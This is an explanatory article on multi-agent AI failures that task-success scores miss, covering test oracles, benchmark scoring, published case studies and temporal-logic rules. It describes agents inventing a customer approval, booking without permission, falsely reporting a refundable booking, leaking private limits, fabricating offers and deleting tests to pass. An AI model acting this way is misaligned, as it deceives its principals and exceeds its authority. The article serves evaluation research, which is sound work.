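# Detecting multi-agent failures that task-success metrics cannot see

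## What does a task-success score check, and what other tests are possible?

An AI agent is a language model with instructions and tools that acts over several steps. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the result and chooses its next action. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats such an agent as a software system in which the model makes the decisions and ordinary code carries them out, tracks state and communicates with outside services. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

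Developers usually judge agents by a task-success score, which measures whether the agents completed the task. Benchmarks tend to base it on the final state or product, such as whether a booking exists, two parties have signed a contract, or the tests pass. An interaction can get a full score even though an agent leaked a secret, skipped an approval, or passed on a false claim along the way. A hidden failure is a fault like these in an interaction that the task-success score counts as a success.

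Most of the evidence for such faults is in the trace, the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, tool results and state changes in one interaction. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call this record a trajectory, include the agent's written reasoning in it, and argue that many failures are visible nowhere else. An agent can fail silently, whereas a conventional program often throws an exception at the point where it goes wrong. The consequences of a bad decision early in a run may appear only many steps later.

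When several agents take part, it matters whom they serve. In a team, all of them serve one principal. In Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, a lead agent assigns searches to subagents that run in parallel, then combines what they find. Ge and colleagues report that users complained that its answers missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system.

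Agents can also serve different principals, as when a traveller's agent bargains with a hotel's agent. Each agent then has information it should keep from the other, and a lower price benefits the traveller at the hotel's expense. Sharing the customer's budget, which is routine within a team, would be a leak in a negotiation. Testing each agent alone will not show how agents behave together in a team or a negotiation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system of several agents and their human operators. They note that some behaviour arises only in the full system, and that outputs that are valid individually may conflict when combined.

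### How benchmarks score success

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench shows the usual method in its simplest form. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put an agent into conversation with a simulated customer, played by a second language model. The agent has a policy document to follow and tools that read or change a database. Each task contains an instruction for the simulated customer, which the agent cannot see, and a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, a program computes

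$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the listed changes produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain strings. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, refunds the right card, makes no other change to the database, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its messages.

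*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives the standard reason for checking only the final state: several different sequences of tool calls can satisfy the same request, so a comparison with one fixed sequence would fail agents that did nothing wrong. This method requires task writers to make sure that only one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues reworked the customers' instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find the ones with suspiciously low success rates.

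They also acknowledged that a score of 1 may be necessary for a good episode but not sufficient. An agent might violate the policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still score 1.

The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has more components. *SpeechGym* (2026), which reuses its evaluator, lists five: the database comparison, the required strings, a check that the agent called the required tools with the right arguments, the final state of the user's device, and assertions in plain language such as "the agent confirmed the refund". Each task uses some of these, and the evaluator multiplies their scores, so a single zero fails the run. However, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, observe that most tasks in this family of benchmarks leave the action and communication checks out of the main score, and that a single check on the end state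 does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

Other benchmarks compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. This is easy to do, but when the answer is text, small differences in wording can change the result. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, points out that τ-bench's search for required strings depends on the language of the conversation, unlike its database comparison.

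Unit tests, small programs that each check one expected result, are the usual way to score coding agents. They can also check for side effects. According to the benchmark comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate everyday apps through code, checks both whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unwanted changes. But a test suite only approximates what its author intended. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut, and some did so by deleting tests.

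A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a language model marks one by one. It can cover conduct as well as results. Each plain-language assertion in τ²-bench is in effect one such criterion. The drawback is that a person or model must read the trace and interpret it.

Faults that don't show in the end state matter more as agents improve, because when nearly every run passes, the remaining faults are likely to be in passing runs. Keren and colleagues measured Gemini-3-Flash at 0.82 to 0.94 on τ²-bench. It scored only 0.28 to 0.61 on harder tasks that they generated, so the high scores partly reflect easy tasks.

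### A hotel booking between two agents

In a constructed example of this gap, a buyer's agent is looking for a hotel room for a customer. It has a private limit of $200 a night, must get a refundable room and needs the customer's approval before it books. The hotel's agent has a private minimum of $120 a night. The interaction runs as follows.

1. The hotel's agent quotes $190.
2. The buyer's agent reveals that its limit is $200.
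3. The hotel's agent raises the price to $195.
4. The buyer's agent writes "my customer approved". There is no approval on record.
5. The buyer's agent books a non-refundable room at $195.
6. The buyer's agent reports to its customer that it has made a refundable booking.

The task-success score depends only on whether a booking exists. One does, so the run passes.

The hotel's agent did nothing wrong by using what it learned to benefit its principal, at least if its instructions let it raise a quote. The buyer's agent committed all five faults, across four events: it gave away the limit, claimed an approval it did not have, booked without that approval, booked the wrong kind of room, and told its customer something false. The leak has a visible cost of $5 a night. The false report may cost more, since a customer who believes the room is refundable may cancel the trip and expect the money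 back.

A stricter score would catch some of these failures. If the program also read the refund terms in the booking record, event 5 would make the run fail. Checking the price is harder. τ-bench can require one exact final database because each of its tasks has one correct outcome, but both sides in this negotiation would accept any price from $120 to $200, and $195 is within the buyer's limit. The end state also doesn't preserve the order of events. A program could look for an approval record, but unless the records include times, it couldn't tell whether the customer approved before or after the booking. The leak could affect the booking record only through the price, which would have been acceptable anyway.

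So whether a failure is hidden depends on the score as well as the agent. Booking the wrong room type goes undetected if the score checks only that a booking exists, but is detected when the score includes the refund terms.

### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the program handled it acceptably. Any procedure that makes this decision is a test oracle, a term that first appeared in William Howden's work in 1978. DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Howden describes the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements. In the same passage, he counts intermediate traces of a program's variables as output to check, alongside final values,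 so the original idea does not limit an oracle to the end state.

In 1982 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to what she called non-testable programs. People write some programs because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the output with. As one remedy, Weyuker and Davis proposed a pseudo-oracle, which is an independently written second version of the program whose output should agree with the first's. A negotiating agent resembles these programs in that its principal sends it to find out what price it can get, and nobody knows the correct figure beforehand.

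The standard survey of the field dates from 2015. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle $D$ as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observations and returns true (acceptable) or false. It may be partial, with no verdict at all on some sequences, and a probabilistic version returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. They compare $D$ with an imaginary ground truth $G$ that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts really is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable:

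$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a), \qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

Yao and colleagues describe their score as necessary but not sufficient for a good episode. In these terms, the score is complete but not sound, because every good episode passes but some bad ones, the hidden failures, can pass too.

Barr and colleagues sort 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle's information comes from. The largest group, 317, concerns specified oracles, which judge behaviour against an explicit statement of what is required, allowed or forbidden. For the hotel booking, one rule might be that the approval log must contain the customer's approval before any booking call. A program can check this on the trace, and event 5 breaks the rule. The agent's message at event 4 makes no difference, because the rule refers only to the log. The survey notes that often nobody has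 written a specification, that existing ones can be imprecise, and that someone has to connect their abstract terms with concrete output. For example, if the customer had answered "sounds good" to an earlier message about a $180 room, the tester would have to decide whether that was an approval.

Another 245 publications concern derived oracles, which take their standard from documentation, an earlier version of the system or other runs. Suppose a tester repeats the negotiation many times with a private limit of $250 instead of $200. The opening quote of $190 is below both limits, so the higher limit gives the buyer no reason to pay more. If the final price still rises with the limit, the agent is probably revealing the limit. This kind of rule is called a metamorphic relation. It connects the results of two or more runs and does not require the tester to know the correct price in any of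 them.

Implicit oracles, covered in 76 publications, rely on general knowledge that applies to nearly any program, such as the fact that a crash or a deadlock is a fault. If the two agents had repeated the same offers endlessly, a simple loop detector would have caught it without any information about hotels. But in the six events, every message gets an answer and the booking call succeeds, so an implicit oracle would not detect a fault.

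The remaining 56 publications deal with cases that have no automatic oracle, so a person has to decide. Suppose that at event 2 the buyer's agent had written only that it "would struggle to go much above $190". A reader might take this as ordinary bargaining or as a strong hint about the limit, and a rule written in advance is unlikely to settle which it is. Human judgement is expensive, and much of the research in this group is about giving people fewer and more readable cases to review.

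*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review that extends the scheme of Barr and colleagues, separates the source of an oracle's authority from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. Under this distinction, an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads a trace and gives a verdict on it, does not need to be classified as a fifth kind of oracle. A judge that applies the written refund rule still takes its authority from the specification. A judge that receives only the question "did the agent behave well?" has little to rely on except what the model absorbed in training, so its verdicts deserve less trust.

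### Why agents make the problem harder

A tester of a conventional program can often choose an input, write down the expected output and compare it with the actual output. Huo and colleagues argue that for agents correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can produce different, equally acceptable responses, and that what is acceptable may depend on context, phrasing and who is asking. The buyer's agent could have countered at $150, asked about weekday rates first, or walked away and come back. A test oracle has to accept all of these and still reject the run in which the agent booked without approval.

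Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times each on the same 200 τ²-bench tasks, which an initial screen had selected from 278. GPT-5-mini passed on some runs and failed on others for 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking for 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 94. Some of that variation may come from the simulated customer, which is also a language model, and the screened tasks may not be typical of the whole benchmark. Even so, a single pass on a task with mixed results is weak evidence that the next run will pass.

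Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ independent runs of a task succeed. If a task has $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

In 2024, GPT-4o's figure on the retail tasks was about 61% for one run and about 25% for eight. The measure misses the same failures as the underlying score, because it counts a run with a hidden failure as a success. But testers also need repeated runs to find hidden failures that happen only occasionally. If the buyer's agent has a 10% chance of revealing its limit in each run, a tester who reads a single trace will probably miss it, and reading ten independent runs gives only a 65% chance of seeing it at least once.

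Much of what matters in an interaction is also in free text. A program that searches the report at event 6 for the word "refundable" would miss "you can cancel any time and get your money back", and it would find the word in "this room is not refundable". Once someone has worked out what the report asserts, the booking record shows that it is false, but not why. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task's outcome and the final report do not by themselves establish what the system judged to be true when it reported. The buyer's agent may have misread the hotel's terms, or read them correctly and misreported them. An oracle for honesty can therefore mistake a factual error for dishonesty or pass a dishonest report. The most direct evidence is the model's written reasoning, but it may be incomplete, and testers cannot always obtain it.

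Commercial monitoring platforms already record tool calls and intermediate decisions, but Huo and colleagues find that these records are usually kept separate from the test suite. Developers read them when debugging but rarely turn what they look for into repeatable automatic checks.

### Measuring how often a check is wrong

Since no practical oracle for agents is both sound and complete, the useful question about any check is how often it errs, and in which direction. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* borrows two terms from decision theory. A miss occurs when the tester believes that a program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly. Three rates follow:

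$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{faulty runs flagged}}{\text{all faulty runs}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound runs flagged}}{\text{all sound runs}},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{faulty runs flagged}}{\text{all runs flagged}}.$$

As Barr and colleagues define the terms, a sound oracle detects every failure (100% recall), and a complete oracle raises no false alarms.

Chen's audit of τ-bench shows that a check's recall can be very low without anyone noticing. The benchmark's scoring function works out the correct final database by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, and it never restores the agent's result. The benchmark's own program is unaffected because it records the agent's result before the reset. Chen's test program scored each episode a second time after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. It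 recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database. The faulty set-up had therefore flagged 126 episodes when 1,437 should have failed, a recall of at most 9%. After the correction, the overall success rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

Precision needs more care than recall or the false-alarm rate because it depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 40 bookings in 1,000 lack the customer's approval, and a check for this has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 36 of the 40 faulty runs and 48 of the 960 sound ones, so its precision is 43%, and more than half of the runs it sends to a human reviewer are sound. If 400 bookings in 1,000 lacked approval, the same check would have a precision of 92%. As an agent improves and faults become rarer, most of the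 flags from an unchanged check can therefore become false alarms.

The rates also depend on whether one counts runs or faults. A check of only the booking's refund terms will flag the hotel run, which is a success if one counts runs but only one detection out of five if one counts faults. A developer who fixes the refund problem and sees the run pass will ship an agent that still tells hotels its limit.

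## What goes wrong in interactions that are scored as successes?

The hotel booking example is invented, but researchers have recorded the same kinds of fault in real runs where the agents still closed a deal or delivered working code. Their studies show what these failures look like more clearly than how common they are.

### Agents that take over the other side's role

A language model playing a customer sometimes starts to talk like the seller. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) say an agent is "echoing" when it abandons its assigned role and mirrors the agent it is talking to.

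Shekkizhar and colleagues paired a customer's agent with a seller's agent in each conversation. Each agent's instructions gave it a role, a goal and a private scoring rule. For example, the hotel customer's agent gained a point for every dollar the nightly price was below $150 and five points for getting Wi-Fi, and it was told not to reveal its budget. Each agent had its own tools, and the two exchanged only messages. The researchers combined 22 configurations of the customer's agent, which differed in model and reasoning effort, with three of the seller's agent. They ran each of the 66 pairings at least ten times, producing over 2,500 conversations in four domains: hotel bookings, car sales, supply-chain purchasing and medical consultations, where the agents played a patient and a doctor.

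In one hotel booking, the hotel's agent offered late checkout for another $20. The customer's agent, running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking. In a supply-chain conversation, the supplier's agent had no details of the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer's agent, running on OpenAI's o3, made up the supplier's offer of 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, delivered within 25 days.

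The agents completed the task in 93.2% of runs. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those runs, so every case they report is a hidden failure, but we cannot tell from their data whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely. The echoing rate ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and domain. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain purchases. Across the same three domains, Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of runs and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. Most models echoed less or not at all in medical consultations, although Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30% of them.

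The customer's agent lost its role more often than the seller's agent. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because training mostly teaches models to serve customers, not to act as them, but they did not test this. On average, the first echo came between the seventh and eighth turn, so testing only short conversations would miss many cases.

More reasoning reduced echoing only slightly. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for the others, and the rate was almost the same at low, medium and high effort. Telling the agent that it represented only the customer's interests helped some models modestly and Gemini-2.5-Flash not at all. Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every message worked best, bringing the rate down to 9%. That test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble combining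 tools with structured output. Since Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed the most, comparing the 9% with an average over all models would exaggerate the benefit.

These rates depend on an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which read each conversation along with a description of both roles and some telltale phrases, such as a customer's agent writing "we look forward to welcoming you". It reported whether an agent had lost its role, which one, and in which message. Human reviewers read 150 conversations without seeing the verdicts and agreed with 91.1% of them. If the reviewers were right, the judge's precision was 86.7% and its recall 95.1%.

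That recall is probably too high. The reviewers' sample had equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, whereas unflagged ones are more common in the full data, so the sample contains too few of the judge's misses. The published figures imply that reviewers found echoing in about 4.5% of the conversations the judge had passed. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations. At that rate its recall would be

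$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.867}{0.28 \times 0.867 + 0.72 \times 0.045} \approx 0.88.$$

The separate comparison gave the same conversations to four judges. GPT-4o flagged the fewest and GPT-4.1 the most, at 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that their published rates may be too low. But correcting GPT-4o's 28% for the false alarms and misses found in the hand review still gives about 28%, so the other judges may instead be raising more false alarms. Reviewers did not check those judges, so this remains unsettled.

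All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not carry over to current models. But the study shows that an agent can lose track of whom it represents and still complete the transaction.

### Agents with private information

A larger study with the same lead author, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), aimed to list the ways agents fail when each has its own principal. It recorded over 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent worked in its own container, with documents, passwords and network access that the others did not share. Agents could list one another, exchange messages and wait for replies. In some scenarios they had a common goal, such as preparing a legal memo from documents that different agents held. In others their interests partly or wholly conflicted, as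 in contract negotiations.

The study evaluates each run at three layers. The first is the state of the environment, recorded in a log of tool calls and changes. The second is the correctness of the final product, which corresponds to a task-success score. The third is conduct, which an LLM judge scores by reading each agent's messages for disclosure, disloyalty to the principal, failure to verify and misrepresentation. The layers can partly be checked against one another. Only the log can show whether an agent that wrote "I filed it" did so. But a gap in the log can make a true statement look like a fabrication, so people checked statements flagged as fabrications by hand.

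Shekkizhar and colleagues used the traces to derive 20 failure modes in four categories. The table gives one example of each category, with the final product's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Modes | Example | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead agent on an employee handbook review contacted neither of the two agents available to it. | 0.87 |
| Grounding and record consistency | 5 | A zoning report stated that nobody had supplied the relevant ordinance. The only other agent had it. | 0.91 |
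| Verification | 4 | A coordinator cited four news outlets on another agent's word, without opening any of them. | 1.0 |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | While confirming an agreed lease, the seller's agent sent the buyer's agent its private minimum price. | 1.0 |

Whether the runs at 0.87 and 0.91 contain hidden failures depends on where one sets the pass mark. The other two had full marks.

Some of the cases closely resemble the hotel example. In one contract negotiation, an agent reported that terms were "Approved and filed", but its lead agent could find no record of approval. In the commerce scenarios, buyers' agents routinely told sellers about the buyers' private spending policies.

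The conduct layer mattered most in a dispute over a service contract. A vendor had failed to deliver the promised level of service, and its client wanted credits. The two agents agreed on $24,000 and a new uptime commitment of 99.95%, and filed matching records. The deal passed all ten checks, five for each side, which covered points such as whether the amount was within each agent's authority and whether the records acknowledged the outage. But the vendor's agent broke an instruction to keep its findings about the causes of the incidents confidential. To explain why it would not pay for one incident, it told the client's agent that the client's own traffic had caused the delay.

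The judge gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10 for disclosure. Higher scores appear to mean worse conduct, since the seller's agent that revealed its minimum price, despite an express prohibition, received a 9. A 4 would then be a moderate leak. The vendor's agent was arguably even serving its principal, because it used the confidential finding to avoid paying more.

There were also losses in the contract negotiations, where different terms in 73 of 175 valid agreements would have made at least one side better off without making the other worse off. The filings matched and the contracts were valid, so a check for a signed agreement would have passed them all.

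Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent tested another agent's factual claim by fetching the source document or querying the database again, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation and some noticed that a claim contradicted their own records. Agents verified only what the scenario's rules required them to. In one scenario, a release agent had to run a numerical test before approving a trained model. It rejected the first version after finding a large discrepancy, and later versions passed. The experiment's design partly explains the lack of source checks, because much of the evidence was in another agent's private container. The result is more informative in cases where both agents could have reached the source.

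A team's score can also depend almost entirely on one member. In the legal scenarios, replacing the lead agent changed the result, while replacing the specialists made no consistent difference. The rubric covered only the final document, which the lead agent wrote, so a specialist could have contributed nothing, or leaked information, without affecting the score.

The study does not estimate how often any of this happens. Analysis agents did much of the tagging, and although people checked the most important tags, Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed failures. This makes claims that something never occurred especially uncertain. Each model also ran only in software that suited it, so the effects of the model and the software are hard to separate. Some scenarios invited misconduct, either by privately instructing an agent to hide evidence or by suggesting that buyers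 collude, and no buyers colluded without that suggestion.

### Patches that pass their tests and stay vulnerable

Agents that all serve one principal can produce hidden failures too. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Four of the frameworks use several agents, often with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and the other three use one. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced valid output.

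Bai and colleagues flagged a patch if it parsed and passed the available functional tests but failed either of two security checks. One was a static analyser, which scans code for dangerous patterns without running it, and the other was a score for how easily an attacker might exploit the code. They reviewed the 252 flagged patches by hand and confirmed 170, a precision of 67%.

One task was to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check, renamed some variables and left the shell call in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task called for, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could bypass. In the other 52, the repair introduced a new vulnerability. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the cases as critical.

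The multi-agent frameworks produced 115 of the 170 runs. Most of these runs included a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the problem. In one run, the planner broke a file-reading task into steps but left out the requirement that users stay inside a safe directory. The engineer implemented the plan as written. The reviewer checked that the code matched the plan and approved it.

The 170 patches leave out those that were made secure when a reviewer caught a flaw and the engineer fixed it, so they don't show that reviewer agents are useless. Measuring the reviewers' recall would also require knowing how many flaws they caught.

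The figure of 170 out of 1,030 is also not an estimate of how often agents write vulnerable patches, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to cover many kinds of failure, not to represent ordinary work, and used only Python and one small model from 2024. The total includes runs that failed the functional tests, so the vulnerable share of passing patches in this sample must be higher than 17%.

### Why failure taxonomies leave most of these cases out

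The usual reference for multi-agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they derived its 14 failure modes by reading more than 200 traces. About 42% of the failures came from how people specified the system, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from poor verification of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, and that a language model labelled these traces.

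Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure when the system misses its objective. Their percentages therefore describe what goes wrong in runs that a task-success score would already mark down, and don't measure how often the same faults occur in successful runs. Bai and colleagues criticize failure taxonomies in general on the same grounds, saying that they depend on visible signals such as a crash or an unfinished task.

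MAST also assumes that the agents are on the same side. It counts withholding information from another agent as a failure, though doing so may be a duty in a negotiation. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their 20 failure modes with MAST's 14 and found that seven of the 20 had no counterpart in MAST. Those seven include collusion against the rules of a market and two parties filing inconsistent records.

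Papers use "silent failure" in two senses. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, tested multi-agent systems built on several frameworks and report that 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system returned an incomplete or factually wrong answer without an error message. A user might not notice, but a benchmark with a reference answer would score the run as a failure. Bai and colleagues use the term for vulnerable patches that had passed the available tests. The 75% is therefore the share of failed runs that look normal, and it can't be used to estimate how often passing runs are faulty.

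Researchers have to examine successful runs deliberately to find the faults in them, as some have done with τ-bench. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to both failed and successful runs of investigation agents. One label, incorrect verification, means that an agent approved an erroneous output. It applied to 14% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash, 43% with Kimi-K2, and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 66%, 83%, and 94% of failed runs, respectively.

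Pitre, Hou and colleagues made a similar comparison for debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). In these debates, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers took 500 debates that ended with the correct answer and asked a language model to list any errors, without telling it the outcome. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates.

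That figure shouldn't be read as a rate of hidden failures. Debates exist so that agents can correct each other, and a mistake that another agent corrects in the next round is a sign that the method works. The human validation also covered only failed debates, so nobody has measured how often the model reports nonexistent errors in successful ones. The share of correct debates with premature consensus, where the agents agree before checking the answer, is more useful. It was 20%, compared with 71% of failed debates. In that 20%, the group reached the right answer without doing much to verify it.

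### Would a finer outcome measure be enough?

A sceptic could accept all these cases and conclude only that the scores were crude. On this view, if the score also covered the price, the contract terms and the security of the code, these would be ordinary failures and nobody would need to read the trace.

A better outcome measure would catch many of these failures, including the non-refundable room. A poor price is visible in the contract if the tester knows what a good one would have been. A tester who wrote the scenario also knows both sides' private preferences, and can compare them with the agreed terms to calculate how much joint value the parties failed to realise. The vulnerabilities that Bai and colleagues found were all in the generated code, and automatic scans detected them, although a third of the flags were wrong. For faults like these, improving the outcome measure is probably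 the best approach, since it is simpler than interpreting a conversation.

Disclosure is different because it may leave no trace in the final state. The $24,000 settlement had already been through ten checks, and an eleventh check on the filed records would not have found the leak, which was in the messages. Suppose the vendor's agent had refused the disputed credit without giving the confidential reason, and the two sides had then filed exactly the same records. A score based on the final state is a function $f$ of that state, so if both runs end in the same state $s$, both receive $f(s)$, however detailed $f$ is.

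Even if leaks are bad only because of their effects, they can't all be detected from results. Repeated runs may well show that an agent that reveals its limit pays more on average, but they would not identify the runs with a leak. Some leaks also have no effect on the deal at hand. In the lease negotiation, the seller's agent revealed its minimum of $350,000 when the terms were already settled. Any cost would come later, for instance if the same buyer returned to negotiate a renewal.

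The definition of "outcome" could also include what each party knows at the end, which would cover disclosure. But the tester would still have to read the trace, because the only evidence of what the buyer's agent learned is the messages it received.

A price-based score can reward a fault. In one car sale from Shekkizhar and colleagues' study of echoing, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied as though it were the dealer, offering to "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted. The customer saved $1,000 because both agents had lost track of who was selling. The study does not compare prices in conversations with and without echoing, so it is unclear whether the fault usually costs the customer money.

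The remaining unchecked claims turned out to be harmless. If the hotel customer would have approved the booking anyway, the invented approval didn't change the final state, and a principal who cares only about results might ignore it. But the same behaviour can be harmless in one run and cause failure in another. In the private-information study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a coordinator relied on another agent's account of four news outlets and got full marks because the account was accurate. In another run of the same type, the only agent with web access wrongly reported that it had none. It had tried one tool, which the system blocked, and never tried another route that would have worked. The agent responsible for filing the answer accepted this report without checking it, and the team scored zero.

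## Which rules can be checked on the record of one interaction?

A rule is a trace property if one trace is enough to decide whether the run obeyed it. Examples are "the customer must approve before any booking call", "the room costs at most $200 a night" and "the agent reports to its customer after booking". "The price does not depend on the private limit" is not a trace property, because a single run doesn't show what the price would have been under a different limit.

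### Safety and liveness

A safety property forbids something. If a run breaks it, a finite beginning of that run (a prefix) proves the violation, and no later event can undo it. For example, if the buyer's agent books without approval, an approval an hour later doesn't undo the violation. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. No prefix can prove a violation, because the required event may still happen, so a violation becomes certain only when the run ends.

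Let $P$ be the set of traces that obey the rule, and let $uv$ be the prefix $u$ followed by the continuation $v$. Then

$$\text{safety: if } \sigma \notin P, \text{ some finite prefix } u \text{ of } \sigma \text{ has } uv \notin P \text{ for every } v,$$

$$\text{liveness: every finite prefix } u \text{ has some } v \text{ with } uv \in P.$$

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proposed the formal definition of liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "get the customer's approval, and don't book before you have it" combines a ban on early booking (safety) with a requirement that approval eventually comes (liveness). An agent that never asks and never books violates only the liveness requirement.

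These definitions come from the study of concurrent programs, some of which never stop. An agent's run does stop, and a tester with the finished trace can then tell whether the agent followed either kind of rule. The difference matters during the run, when a monitor can enforce the ban by refusing the booking call but can only wait for the approval. It also matters when a run hits a time or token limit, because a missing report may mean only that the agent had no chance to write it.

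### Writing a rule as a formula

Testers need a precise notation for such rules, and most use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to computer science in 1977. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published a version for finite traces in 2013. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- $\mathsf{X}\,p$ (next): $p$ holds at the next event.
- $\mathsf{F}\,p$ (finally): $p$ holds now or at some later event.
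- $\mathsf{G}\,p$ (globally): $p$ holds now and at every later event.
- $p\,\mathsf{U}\,q$ (until): $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every event before that.
- $p\,\mathsf{W}\,q$ (weak until): the same, except that $q$ need never hold if $p$ holds to the end.

"No booking before approval" becomes

$$\neg \text{book} \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{approve} \;\equiv\; (\neg \text{book} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{approve}) \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg \text{book}.$$

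*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape for a refund that requires a policy check. The weak until matters here because, under the ordinary until, an agent that rejected every offer as too expensive would break the rule, since no approval ever came.

In the hotel example, "approve" is true only at an event that logs the customer's own approval, and "book" is true only at a booking call.

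| Event | Book | Approve | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The hotel's agent quotes $190 | no | no | obeyed, could still fail |
| 2. The buyer's agent reveals its limit | no | no | obeyed, could still fail |
| 3. The hotel's agent asks $195 | no | no | obeyed, could still fail |
| 4. The buyer's agent writes "my customer approved" | no | no | obeyed, could still fail |
| 5. The buyer's agent books | yes | no | broken for good |
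| 6. The buyer's agent reports | no | no | broken for good |

If the customer had approved between events 3 and 4, the verdict would have changed to "obeyed for good", and that exposes a weakness in the formula. One approval would license every later booking, including a non-refundable room at $195 when the customer had agreed to a refundable one at $180. The rule should therefore match each booking with an approval of the same offer $o$:

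$$\forall o.\; \neg \text{book}(o) \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{approve}(o).$$

By contrast, the rule "every request is eventually answered", written $\mathsf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{answer})$, can't be decided from any prefix of the trace, so the verdict stays open until the run ends. After an unanswered request, the trace doesn't yet satisfy the rule, but an answer would fix that. After the answer, the trace satisfies the rule, but the next request could break it again. If the hotel's two prices count as requests, the buyer's agent answers both and passes, even though one of its answers is the message that leaks the limit.

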